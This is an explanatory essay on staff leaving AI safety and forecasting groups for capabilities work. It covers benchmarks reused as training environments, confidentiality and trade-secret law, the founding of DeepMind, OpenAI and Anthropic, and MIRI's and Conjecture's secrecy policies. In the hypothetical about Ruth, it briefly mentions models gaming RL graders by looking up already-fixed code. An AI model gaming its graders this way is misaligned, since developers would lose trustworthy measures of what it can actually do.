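# When staff leave AI safety and forecasting groups to build AI capabilities: cases, norms and safeguards

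## What a researcher can carry from one employer to another

Some organisations study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), try to reduce them, or measure how fast AI is advancing. Their researchers sometimes leave to found or join companies that make AI systems more capable. Many people in the field think AI is already advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, so they believe a colleague who speeds it up does harm, even if the job change is ordinary. Others welcome faster progress, or think a researcher's next job is her own business. Much of the argument is about whether the researcher took data or secrets with her, or only what she had learned.

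A safety-focused group is an organisation, or a team inside a company, whose stated purpose is to study or reduce risks from AI. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, is one example. A forecasting group measures and predicts AI progress, and may or may not believe AI is dangerous. Epoch AI, for example, tracks trends in computing power and model performance. A capabilities venture is a company or project whose main product makes AI systems more capable. One such company is Mechanize, which three Epoch AI staff founded in April 2025.

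These definitions are based on stated purpose and main product because effects are much harder to sort. Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* that the distinction between capabilities research and alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) has lost most of its meaning. One of his main examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers with safety motives developed the method at OpenAI, which then used it in ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into the field. Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, thinks the launch would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained the model to imitate good dialogues. Ngo responds by citing OpenAI's own finding that raters preferred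 a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations. This is good evidence that the method made models more useful, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT would have fared without it.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured the overlap between safety benchmarks and general capabilities. It scored 26 chat models on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each model's capabilities score was its position on the dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. The researchers then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers use to measure alignment with human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. The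 general tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the two "alignment" measures tracked general ability about as closely as general tests track each other. The researchers also found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would measure something separate. These correlations compare benchmarks across finished models and can't classify any one person's research, but they are a reason not to infer what a job speeds up from the word "safety" in its title.

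### How a test becomes training material

Evaluation and forecasting are dual-use: the same result helps both people who want to restrain AI and people who want to advance it. A forecast of when models will be able to do a full day's work helps officials decide when a rule should take effect and investors decide when to buy. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, shows regulators what a model can do and gives its developer a target. When such work unintentionally speeds up AI development, people in the field call the effect a capability externality.

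Developers can also train models directly on tasks with automatic scoring. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring strategies more likely. An RL environment is the simulated setting for this, together with its tasks and graders. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter, give the example of a code repository at a point in its history when some of its tests fail. The model gets tools to edit the code, and the grader runs the tests. A developer can get a benchmark score by running each task once and reporting the share that the model fixes. The developer can also use the same files to train the model, by running each task 64 or 128 times and rewarding the attempts that pass.

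BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, thinks that designing a good evaluation is most of the work of building an RL environment, because the scoring rubric becomes the reward and the test cases become the training material. Software makers already treat evaluations and training environments as the same thing. NVIDIA's *Benchmarks*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Gym software, describes a single answer-checker that grades both a set of mathematics training problems and well-known public tests such as GSM8K. The team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, recalls in Harbor's *Motivation* being surprised that others used the benchmark for reinforcement learning and to generate training examples. By November 2025 the Terminal-Bench team (2025) had released Harbor, a package for evaluating and improving agents.

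People disagree about how much this matters. In the forum thread *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain…?*, the questioner understood how a benchmark of machine-learning skill would help someone building an AI to do machine-learning research, but not how it would help anyone else. One person replied that regulation needs thresholds, and that policymakers who doubt that AI will amount to much may accept a rule that takes effect only at a certain test result. Another suggested that AI companies already have private benchmarks, so a public one mainly informs everybody else. A third argued that developers already have enough benchmarks and that more would barely change their pace.

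That last answer looks weaker when a benchmark can also be used as an environment. Barber and Denain call making environments and tasks a key bottleneck for scaling capabilities, and they cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. But a benchmark of a few hundred tasks is small compared with that demand, and the people they interviewed said the difficulty was producing many tasks without losing quality. So the benchmark may be worth less to a developer than the ability to make many more like it. One researcher told them that the best builders of environments are probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used".

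### Four things a leaver carries, and nine tools

An evaluator who changes jobs may take files and datasets, including code, task sets, answer keys and records of model runs. She may also know facts she was told or shown in confidence, such as the size of an unreleased model. Her general skill and insight include both what she can do and what she has learned to expect, such as which kinds of task separate a strong model from a weak one. She also brings her reputation and contacts.

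Employers, funders and colleagues have nine main tools for limiting what she does with all this, some of them contracts. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids her to reveal specified information. Such terms outlast the job, according to a Boston Bar Association guide to Massachusetts law. An employee in that state must keep her employer's trade secrets even if she signed nothing. A non-disparagement clause forbids her to criticise the other party, even with facts that are already public, but does not restrict what she may build. Where the courts will enforce it, a non-compete clause bars her from working for or founding a rival for a set time. Without one, she has the right to compete with her old employer as long as she does not use or disclose its trade secrets, according to FindLaw's *The Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine*.

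A data-use agreement states who may use a dataset, for what purpose, and what happens to the data afterwards. The terms can be very short. For example, NVIDIA restricts the test questions in its AgentArena benchmark to internal use and forbids redistribution, so the public software contains the testing procedure without the questions.

Trade-secret law applies to employees even if they never signed an agreement. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western United States, sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must actually be secret, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it so, and it must have economic value because it is secret. Facts can qualify even if an employee has only memorised them, but the personal skills, talents and abilities she develops at work cannot.

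Other tools are internal rules. An infohazard policy sets out which potentially harmful research results staff may share, and with whom. It can take effect long before anyone resigns, by limiting what each person learns. A conflict-of-interest rule requires staff to disclose or give up outside interests that could bias their judgement, such as shares in a company whose models they test. A cooling-off period bars a person from certain jobs or contacts for a fixed time after leaving a post; governments often impose one on departing officials. An informal norm is an expectation among colleagues that isn't written into a contract. People who break one risk criticism, and others may no longer want to work with them or fund them.

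### An invented example

Suppose a researcher named Ruth spends three years at a nonprofit that tests how well AI models repair software. Its benchmark has 400 tasks. The nonprofit has published 250 of them and withholds the other 150 from developers as a holdout set, so that no model can score well by having trained on them. An AI company lets the nonprofit test an unreleased model under an NDA, and Ruth sees that the model performs poorly on repairs that involve many files. She then resigns and founds a company that sells training tasks to AI developers.

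Copied files are the easiest case to judge. If Ruth copies the 150 withheld tasks, she breaks any data-use agreement that covers them, and probably trade-secret law too. Trade-secret law requires the tasks to have economic value, which is in doubt because a nonprofit does not sell its tests, but similar tasks do have a market price. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put a training task at $200 to $2,000, which makes the set worth $30,000 to $300,000. Exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as shared ones, so buyers evidently pay for being the only holder. Retyping the tasks from memory would not help her. Copying also tends to leave evidence, in server logs or in a product whose tasks closely resemble the originals. The 250 public tasks are no longer secret, so only their licence could limit what she does with them.

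The model's weakness with many-file repairs is confidential information that belongs to the AI company, and the NDA clearly forbids Ruth to mention it to an investor. She might instead say nothing and make many-file repairs her first product. An NDA can forbid using confidential information as well as disclosing it, but the company would have to show that she relied on its secret rather than on a hunch anyone might have formed from public results. A strict infohazard policy might have kept the finding from her, but it would also have made her a worse evaluator, because her job was to find such weaknesses.

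Ruth is mostly free to use her contacts. In California, a former employee who uses no trade secrets may even solicit some of the same clients, according to CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce. But the conflict-of-interest rule applies if she sounded out AI companies as customers while she was still grading their models. A cooling-off period could keep her from approaching them for some months. A mutual non-disparagement clause would make things worse for the nonprofit, since it could not publicly object to her new business. She also keeps her reputation, though former colleagues can decline to vouch for her.

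That leaves Ruth's skill, which is most of what her customers are buying. She knows that a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. She also knows that models cheat, for example by looking up a later version of the code with the bug already fixed, and that a grader needs many rounds of repair before it catches them. Barber and Denain have published both points, so neither is secret. But Ruth's feel for applying them to a new task is not written down anywhere, and an NDA can hardly specify it.

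The law deliberately lets employees take general knowledge and skills to a new job. Hrdy (2019), in *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox*, finds that courts in all fifty US states refuse to treat an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience as a trade secret. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings*, a federal court that acts against a threatened leak of trade secrets may not bar someone from taking a job, and may not set conditions on the job merely because of what the person knows. The European Union's trade-secrets directive, in the chapter *Subject matter and scope*, likewise offers no ground for limiting the use of "experience and skills honestly acquired" at work. NSPE, the US engineers' society, applies a similar rule in professional ethics, having ruled that engineers may take general professional knowledge with them but not a former employer's specific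 process.

The line between an employer's secrets and an employee's skill is clear in principle but hard to draw in a case like Ruth's. Suppose the nonprofit had developed its own unpublished method for catching cheating models, and Ruth used it every day for three years. The method could count as a secret process or as part of her craft, and Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, concedes that the two can be difficult to separate. Hrdy argues that many courts ask only whether outsiders knew the information, or whether the employee knew it before she was hired, and so overlook knowledge that is secret to one company but also part of a worker's general skill. As a result, an employee can lose a new job even if she never signed a non-compete.

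A non-compete or a cooling-off period does restrict how Ruth uses her skill, but only by keeping her out of the work altogether, and only until it expires. The non-compete may not apply to her at all, because it bars work for a rival, and a company that sells training tasks is not obviously a rival of a charity that publishes tests. An informal norm against such moves would fit the case best, but it depends on colleagues agreeing that selling training tasks is harmful, and at a forecasting group they may not.

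A researcher's insight can also change a rival's plans without the researcher handing over files or revealing secrets. Ngo quotes the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's account of Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. Irving knew that OpenAI had language models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, its latest public model, but he could not tell his new colleagues. He told them instead that they had better raise their game. He also argued, contrary to DeepMind's chief executive, that text alone holds much of what people know about the world. In 2020, he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

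## Safety circles and the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 2000 to 2021

Irving moved between two companies that people with worries about AI had helped create. Many of those people knew Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. The institute wanted any AI far more intelligent than humans to be safe for them, and for years it planned to build that AI itself, so it was not seen as odd in its circle to fear such a machine and also try to build one.

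The circle also included rich people. Yudkowsky started the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. In March 2009 he spent four hours in a San Francisco airport restaurant with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had made a fortune from Skype and was sceptical about the danger from AI. Tallinn changed his mind, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He later invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups, hoping to steer AI towards safety.

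### DeepMind, 2010

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. Legg had the clearest links to Yudkowsky's circle. His doctoral thesis won a research prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute, according to his speaker biography in TEDAI's *The Transformative Potential of AGI*. The thesis proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence, roughly an agent's expected success across all computable environments, weighted towards simpler ones. Since this definition measures capability, the prize is evidence of Legg's link to the circle but not that he was a safety researcher.

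He did have a plan for safety. Shortly before DeepMind began, he described a parent organisation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. It would back several promising teams, drop those that got nowhere, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team started to make serious progress, the organisation would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible. The plan's weakness is that somebody has to recognise when a team has reached that point and have the power to change course.

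Legg discussed the risks of AI candidly in a 2011 interview with LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's circle gathered, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. He also raised them with people who applied to work at DeepMind. Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future, but she took the job.

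Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a video game developer and a neuroscientist. In June 2026 he recalled pitching investors in 2010 on a two-step plan to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else (McDowell, 2026), and neither step concerned danger.

Nobody left a safety-focused group to found DeepMind. Legg came from a neuroscience unit at University College London. Yudkowsky, from the safety circle, helped introduce the founders to Thiel, their first funder, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. Hassabis spent a year preparing for the meeting, and at a party in Thiel's house he talked about why the bishop and the knight have different strengths in chess although players value them equally. Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider, citing the New York Times. Tallinn's fund skipped the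 first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. Tallinn also sat on the board.

These sums look tiny now, but in 2010 few investors would fund AGI research. The founder's year of preparation for one conversation suggests he had few other prospects. DeepMind is therefore the case in which help from the safety circle most plausibly changed the outcome. That help didn't bring lasting influence, though. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream, according to a *Book review* of Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*. Hassabis disliked fundraising and was not eager to join Google, but the shortage of money led him to sell to it in 2014. After the sale, Tallinn and Thiel no longer had shares they could use to influence the company.

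### OpenAI, 2015

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they distrusted DeepMind under Google's ownership. OpenAI's leading founders came from the technology business and machine learning. Ilya Sutskever, who later directed its work on scaling up language models, had become known for his work on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that succeeded in large part because of extra computing power.

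The safety circle influenced OpenAI's founding mostly through its ideas. In February 2023 Altman tweeted that he thought Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) took the tweet as a retort, since Yudkowsky had been blaming Altman and his peers for endangering humanity. Altman may well have exaggerated to annoy a critic, but he was there when OpenAI's founders made the decision, and his claim about DeepMind fits the other accounts.

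Yudkowsky thinks that founding OpenAI was a terrible idea. According to Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the physicist Michael Nielsen thought that one of the biggest effects of worrying about AI risk had been to create DeepMind and OpenAI and so speed up AI. Berger did not endorse this view. If Nielsen is right, that would be a very large capability externality, in the terms of the previous section. Others in the circle are glad that these two companies took the lead, because they had expected AGI to come from finance or from a big technology company that never thought about the danger.

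People and funders concerned with safety came to OpenAI after its founding. Dario Amodei, whom Tallinn had met through MIRI, joined after working on AI at Google, and Paul Christiano also joined. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million on the advice of Holden Karnofsky, who was sharing a house with Amodei at the time and joined OpenAI's board. Tallinn offered to fund safety research at OpenAI but ultimately gave nothing.

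Critics say the grant kept OpenAI going when Musk, its biggest backer, left soon afterwards, and that it reassured safety researchers who had doubts about OpenAI. But to show that the grant did harm, they would have to compare the actual OpenAI with one that had $30 million less and no Karnofsky on its board. That is much harder than comparing a world with OpenAI to one without it.

### From safety research to GPT-3

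The researchers who later founded Anthropic did their best-known work at OpenAI on making models larger. The journalist Karen Hao, who has written a history of OpenAI, traces this work to a safety project. In 2017 one of Amodei's teams used reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach a simulated agent to do backflips. Amodei wanted to use the same method on something that could discuss human values, so he needed a language model good enough to hold a conversation. OpenAI's first, GPT-1, was too weak. He and other safety researchers worked with its creator, Alec Radford, to train larger ones, up to GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

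Along the way, the team found what it called scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. Each relation is a power law, so doubling one input cuts the model's prediction error by about the same percentage each time, as long as the other two are large enough. Anyone with the equations can estimate how good a much larger model will be before paying to train it. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Amodei published the laws with OpenAI colleagues in January 2020, and all four later co-founded Anthropic.

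Amodei concluded that OpenAI should scale its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, because a lead over rivals would give his researchers time to make the strongest model safe. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a lot, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once. Some colleagues preferred to scale up in smaller steps, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei got his way, and GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

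Before DeepMind, Legg had also planned to build first and concentrate on safety when the system got close. At OpenAI, this approach failed over who got to make the decisions. In June 2020 the company began selling access to GPT-3. According to Hao, Amodei felt that Altman had misled him, and several colleagues complained to board members that Altman let people argue about decisions he had already made.

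### Anthropic, 2020 to 2021

Amodei left OpenAI around the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela, Kaplan, Brown, McCandlish, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and others, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the founders left partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. Hao accepts this but thinks Amodei also wanted more control over how AI developed. These motives are hard to separate, because people who think their leader is unsafe will usually want to be in charge themselves.

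The scaling laws from their own research implied that each new generation of models would need far more money and computing power, so a group that waited might never catch up. One of those who left told Hao that they were "on a clock". This also explains why they started a company that trains frontier models, the most capable of their time, rather than an institute. If safety research needs the strongest models and their price keeps rising, only a business can keep paying for them.

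Anthropic's founders brought mostly skill from OpenAI. They had already published the scaling laws and a description of how GPT-3 worked, so rivals could learn the general method. But very few people had trained a model of that size, and Anthropic started with a team of them. Most of the founders had worked on scaling, which several had taken up for the sake of safety. Olah's research was more directly about safety, since he studied what goes on inside neural networks, and Clark had been OpenAI's policy director.

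The safety community largely welcomed the new company. Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving, and led the first funding round of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, also invested, on Karnofsky's advice. About a year later, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, recommended talented engineers to Anthropic and still does, although its job board lists only Anthropic jobs with some connection to safety.

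Tallinn had mixed feelings about Anthropic even while he was investing in it. He told Semafor that a company focused on safety was good, but that "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed everyone up. He turned down a board seat and argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, declined a chance to invest. He didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought would make disaster more likely. He also expected that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

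### The case against the support

Critics of the support argue that Amodei's group sped up AI twice, first by scaling GPT at OpenAI in the name of safety and then by founding Anthropic, a rival that competed on capabilities. They think nothing Anthropic has done for safety makes up for that.

Amodei and his colleagues thought that someone else would soon have built such models anyway. The critics reply that other companies held back for years. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, asked to pool the company's scattered computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders refused until ChatGPT frightened them. Meta's leaders weren't interested either, and the large Chinese companies treated big language models as one project among many. Even OpenAI's funding depended partly on the scaling work. Bill Gates was the last holdout against Microsoft's first investment, and Hao reports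 that a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 swayed him just enough.

DeepMind began work on Gopher before ChatGPT, which seems to support Amodei, but Gopher is weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had never scaled, because Irving had brought his views on scaling from OpenAI. There is fairly good evidence that Amodei's group made large models arrive earlier, but how much earlier is a guess. The critics guess that OpenAI's existence sped up development by at least a few years.

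A second defence of scaling was based on what people at OpenAI called hardware overhang. The argument was that chips keep getting better and cheaper whether or not anyone trains large models on them, so if developers wait, they can later scale up very suddenly, leaving less time for anyone to adapt. Christiano still thinks this effect was real. He guesses that it outweighs all the extra safety research that people would have done had AI been moving more slowly five years earlier. Critics answer that demand creates supply. Microsoft built more data centres for OpenAI, Nvidia produced more chips, and Altman sought money to make even more. Christiano's argument depends on the chip supply growing independently of demand from AI companies, which becomes less plausible as those companies order more of the world's chips.

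The critics also see a pattern across all three foundings. People who fear AI distrust the current leader, whether Google's DeepMind or Altman's OpenAI, and back new founders who promise to be more careful. The new company then needs far more money than its early supporters can supply, so it turns to a technology giant. Google bought DeepMind, Microsoft financed OpenAI, and Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic. After that, the early supporters have little influence over the company. OpenAI's exit agreements, which became a scandal in 2024, were one sign of how far such a company can move away from what those supporters expected.

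Anthropic's early record fits this pattern only in part. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and kept it for research. Tallinn cites this as a case of real restraint. In March 2023 the company wrote that it did not want to speed up capabilities progress, and that it had begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. A month later the press obtained an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best models at the time.

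Some supporters had expected more restraint. Moskovitz believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen came away from a long talk with Amodei in October 2022 with a similar impression, that the company would build models at the frontier but release only second-best ones and wait for others to move first. Some employees have since said that Anthropic worked this way for a time but never committed to it. The supporters may have read too much into what Amodei told them. But people gave the company money and goodwill partly because of that impression, and nobody had written it down where they could hold the company to it.

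### A seat at the frontier

Defenders of Anthropic argue that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, only people who don't worry will build it. Progress would also slow a little, but they doubt that a small delay is worth handing over the most important companies in the world. The argument depends on how many capable researchers would stay away. If there are plenty of others, abstaining changes the character of the companies but hardly slows them down. In 2020, though, very few people had trained a model like GPT-3, and a refusal by that group might have delayed the field considerably.

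They also believe that useful safety research comes mainly from people who work on the strongest models, because weaker ones don't show the behaviour that needs fixing. Anthropic has published a lot of such research. One employee, who joined in 2021 because he thought it an extraordinarily good way to help, says the critics are wrong about both the facts and the value of this work. Before joining, he wrote down conditions under which he would resign, and he says that none has been met. He knows things that outsiders don't, but the company pays him, so his testimony shows little more than that a thoughtful insider can hold this view.

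The critics reply that no safety result from Anthropic or its founders has been important enough to justify the speed-up, and that research into how models work internally lags far behind the growth of the models. This dispute rests on a disagreement about whether practical work on current systems can make advanced AI safe. People who think it can want careful researchers as close to those systems as possible, and accept some acceleration to make that happen. The main critics think no such method can keep an AGI under control permanently, so they see no value in having even responsible people work at the frontier.

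Another reason to want the seat is influence over other companies and governments. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which Anthropic binds itself to safety rules and competitors feel pressure to match them. The idea has some merit. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the release of stronger models to safety measures, and both OpenAI and DeepMind soon issued policies of their own. By 2026 Anthropic was also letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The critics respond that voluntary policies let companies delay binding laws, and that Anthropic opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, until legislators amended it.

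### "Someone else would fund it"

Investors have a separate defence, which works even for those who wish Anthropic didn't exist. If the company would have raised the money anyway, a safety-minded investor does no harm by supplying it and takes shares that would otherwise have gone to someone with no interest in safety. Tallinn told Semafor in April 2023 that his philosophy had been to "displace money that doesn't care".

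He has since described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that in most alternative scenarios he can imagine, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies started by people who left OpenAI. His giving rises and falls with his wealth, so he has more to give if AI companies do well. He thinks his donations matter most if AI moves fast, which is also when his shares in AI companies would be worth most.

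Suppose an investor's cheque makes it 1% more likely that a dangerous company gets started. He is then responsible for one hundredth of the expected harm, yet he can give away all of his profit. This case for investing works only if he considers his own cheque alone. If ten investors reason the same way, each can be nearly dispensable even though together they may have made the company possible. Tallinn grants that the criticism is fair if one asks what policy everyone in his position should follow. Dai, whose refusal prompted that concession, doubts that one investor's choice much affects what others choose, and he defends the refusal on ordinary moral grounds.

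The strength of the argument also depends on the year. Altman describes AGI as far outside respectable opinion when DeepMind was looking for its first money, so Thiel could hardly have claimed in 2010 that others were waiting to invest. By 2021 GPT-3 had excited the industry, and even a leading critic of the support accepts that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists. Considering only the money, Tallinn seems to be right.

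Tallinn and Moskovitz supplied more than money. When people known for worrying about AI invest in a company, engineers who share the worry take it as a sign that they can work there in good conscience. Tallinn says that pointing to such investors may have helped Anthropic recruit at first, though he isn't sure. He also believes that the founders chose investors like him because they didn't want venture capital's profit motive to shape their early strategy. If so, his money had a value to them that other money didn't, which weakens the claim that it made no difference. It also counts in favour of the investment, since a company that had answered to venture capitalists from the beginning might well have been less careful.

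By the spring of 2023 Tallinn thought his attempt at steering had not worked. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded, had organised an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and he was disappointed that Anthropic and other AI companies he had funded didn't sign it. Clark replied that Anthropic has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still called Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other AI company he had seen, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be doing such work. Even so, he later thought that a world in which he had declined to invest was not obviously better.

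He couldn't easily sell the shares, which made it hard to carry out the part of his policy about spending the proceeds. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which handles about half of his giving, grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, but he has called illiquidity a big constraint and admits that the policy works badly if AGI comes very soon. Dai raises a different difficulty. When someone asked whether he regretted missing a return of perhaps 350 times his money, given how much good it could do, he said no, because he finds it hard to identify people and projects he can trust not to make things worse.

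A return of that size made Anthropic an extremely profitable investment for its early backers, but it doesn't show that backing the company made AI safer. The critics, too, expected the money to produce a hugely successful competitor, and what investors will pay now is poor evidence of what they would have paid in 2021. The return also makes Dai's worry about bias more pressing, since much of the money that donors concerned with humanity's long-term future hope to give away is now in Anthropic shares.

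## Written secrecy rules at safety groups, 2018 to 2023

While Amodei's team at OpenAI was training larger language models for the sake of safety, MIRI was trying to keep its safety research from helping anyone build AI. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results private. Conjecture, a London AI company that works on safety, adopted a more detailed policy in 2022, and in 2023 a forum post proposed a rule for individual researchers. A researcher who leaves a safety group may know things that could speed up AI. These rules were early attempts to write down what she owes the people who told her, though none was designed mainly for people who change jobs.

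### MIRI closes its research

In *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called the institute's new policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. This departed from the practice of AI researchers, who routinely post papers online before peer review. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), MIRI was the first to stop openly publishing all of its findings. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences.

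MIRI mainly wanted to protect a line of research it had begun in 2017. It was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting its parameters in many small steps. The alternative would be easier to understand and to direct at a chosen goal. Soares called the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense.

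Soares used two comparisons to explain why such work might be dangerous. The first was interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number. It shows how large a rounding error could be but doesn't make computers faster, so if MIRI's ideas were like that, MIRI should publish them widely. The second was probability theory. A programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily. If MIRI's ideas were more like probability theory, they might lead other people to more capable AI five or ten years later, and nobody could tell in advance which ideas would do so. He therefore wanted to delay releases, possibly for a very long time.

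This argument is weaker if AGI is near, because MIRI's ideas would then come too late to affect how anyone builds it. MIRI's staff disagreed about how near AGI was, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

Soares also thought that secrecy would help MIRI's researchers think. Some of them, including Soares himself, had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet worked out. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new policy, a researcher could tell colleagues about an idea first and worry about its dangers only if MIRI wanted to publish it. The only evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own reports, and a retreat may help people think for other reasons. Soares also said that MIRI would save time by not writing up half-formed ideas that few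 outsiders could use.

The policy allowed exceptions. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI, agreed with the institute that his research would remain public by default.

MIRI had become secretive internally before the announcement, according to Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she recalls managers telling staff not to ask each other what they were working on, in case the question forced someone to reveal that they had a secret project. Researchers were to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. People also discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, because they thought discussing this openly would make it arrive sooner. By that standard, much of what a forecasting group publishes would be hazardous. This is one person's account,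 and others have disputed it. If it is accurate, someone leaving MIRI would have known little about most of its secret projects, and researchers would have had trouble checking one another's work.

### What became of the secret research

Soares listed the drawbacks he expected. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to work with them before hiring. It would do less to speed up other safety researchers' work, get less useful criticism from them, and have trouble showing donors that its own work deserved support. Keeping secrets would also take effort and strain relationships. He expected MIRI to face most of these drawbacks in full but still thought its research would go faster overall.

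Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the main project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Outside researchers couldn't help him find out because they had never seen the details. Some staff left. Most of MIRI's other research was also secret by default, and MIRI warned that what it did publish was unrepresentative of the whole.

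Raising money was less of a problem than Soares had feared. In 2020 MIRI received about $6.4 million and decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser. But more than four fifths of the money came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both already knew MIRI, so MIRI's fundraising doesn't show that a new group could raise money for work it refuses to describe.

In January 2023 the forum post *Has private AGI research made independent safety research…?* still treated the policy as in force. That year MIRI decided to concentrate on policy and communications, having lost most hope that alignment research would succeed in time. According to the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, MIRI would continue some research and expand the research team, partly to communicate its results better. Secrecy mattered less after that, whether or not MIRI formally dropped the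 rule.

The data Clark hoped for are hard to interpret. Because the secret project failed, nobody can tell whether publishing it would have sped up AI. It is also impossible to tell whether outside criticism would have saved the project or just ended it sooner.

### Conjecture's three classes of secrecy

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) set out a procedure, whereas MIRI's announcement had explained a default. Conjecture published the policy partly so that other groups could copy it. It applies only to information that could help someone build AGI sooner, not to facts that would merely embarrass the company. The clearest examples are code, techniques and theories for training neural networks faster. The policy also covers Conjecture's use of, or even interest in, a technique that someone else has already published, because an employee who mentioned that the company had found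 a public paper useful might draw attention to the technique.

Conjecture's policy classes every project as secret, private or public. Only the people on a precise list may know about a secret project. Private information may circulate within named groups, such as the whole company or certain outside alignment researchers, but nobody may put it in a paper or on a forum. Anyone may discuss public information. Conjecture advised its staff to use the private class sparingly because its boundaries are vague.

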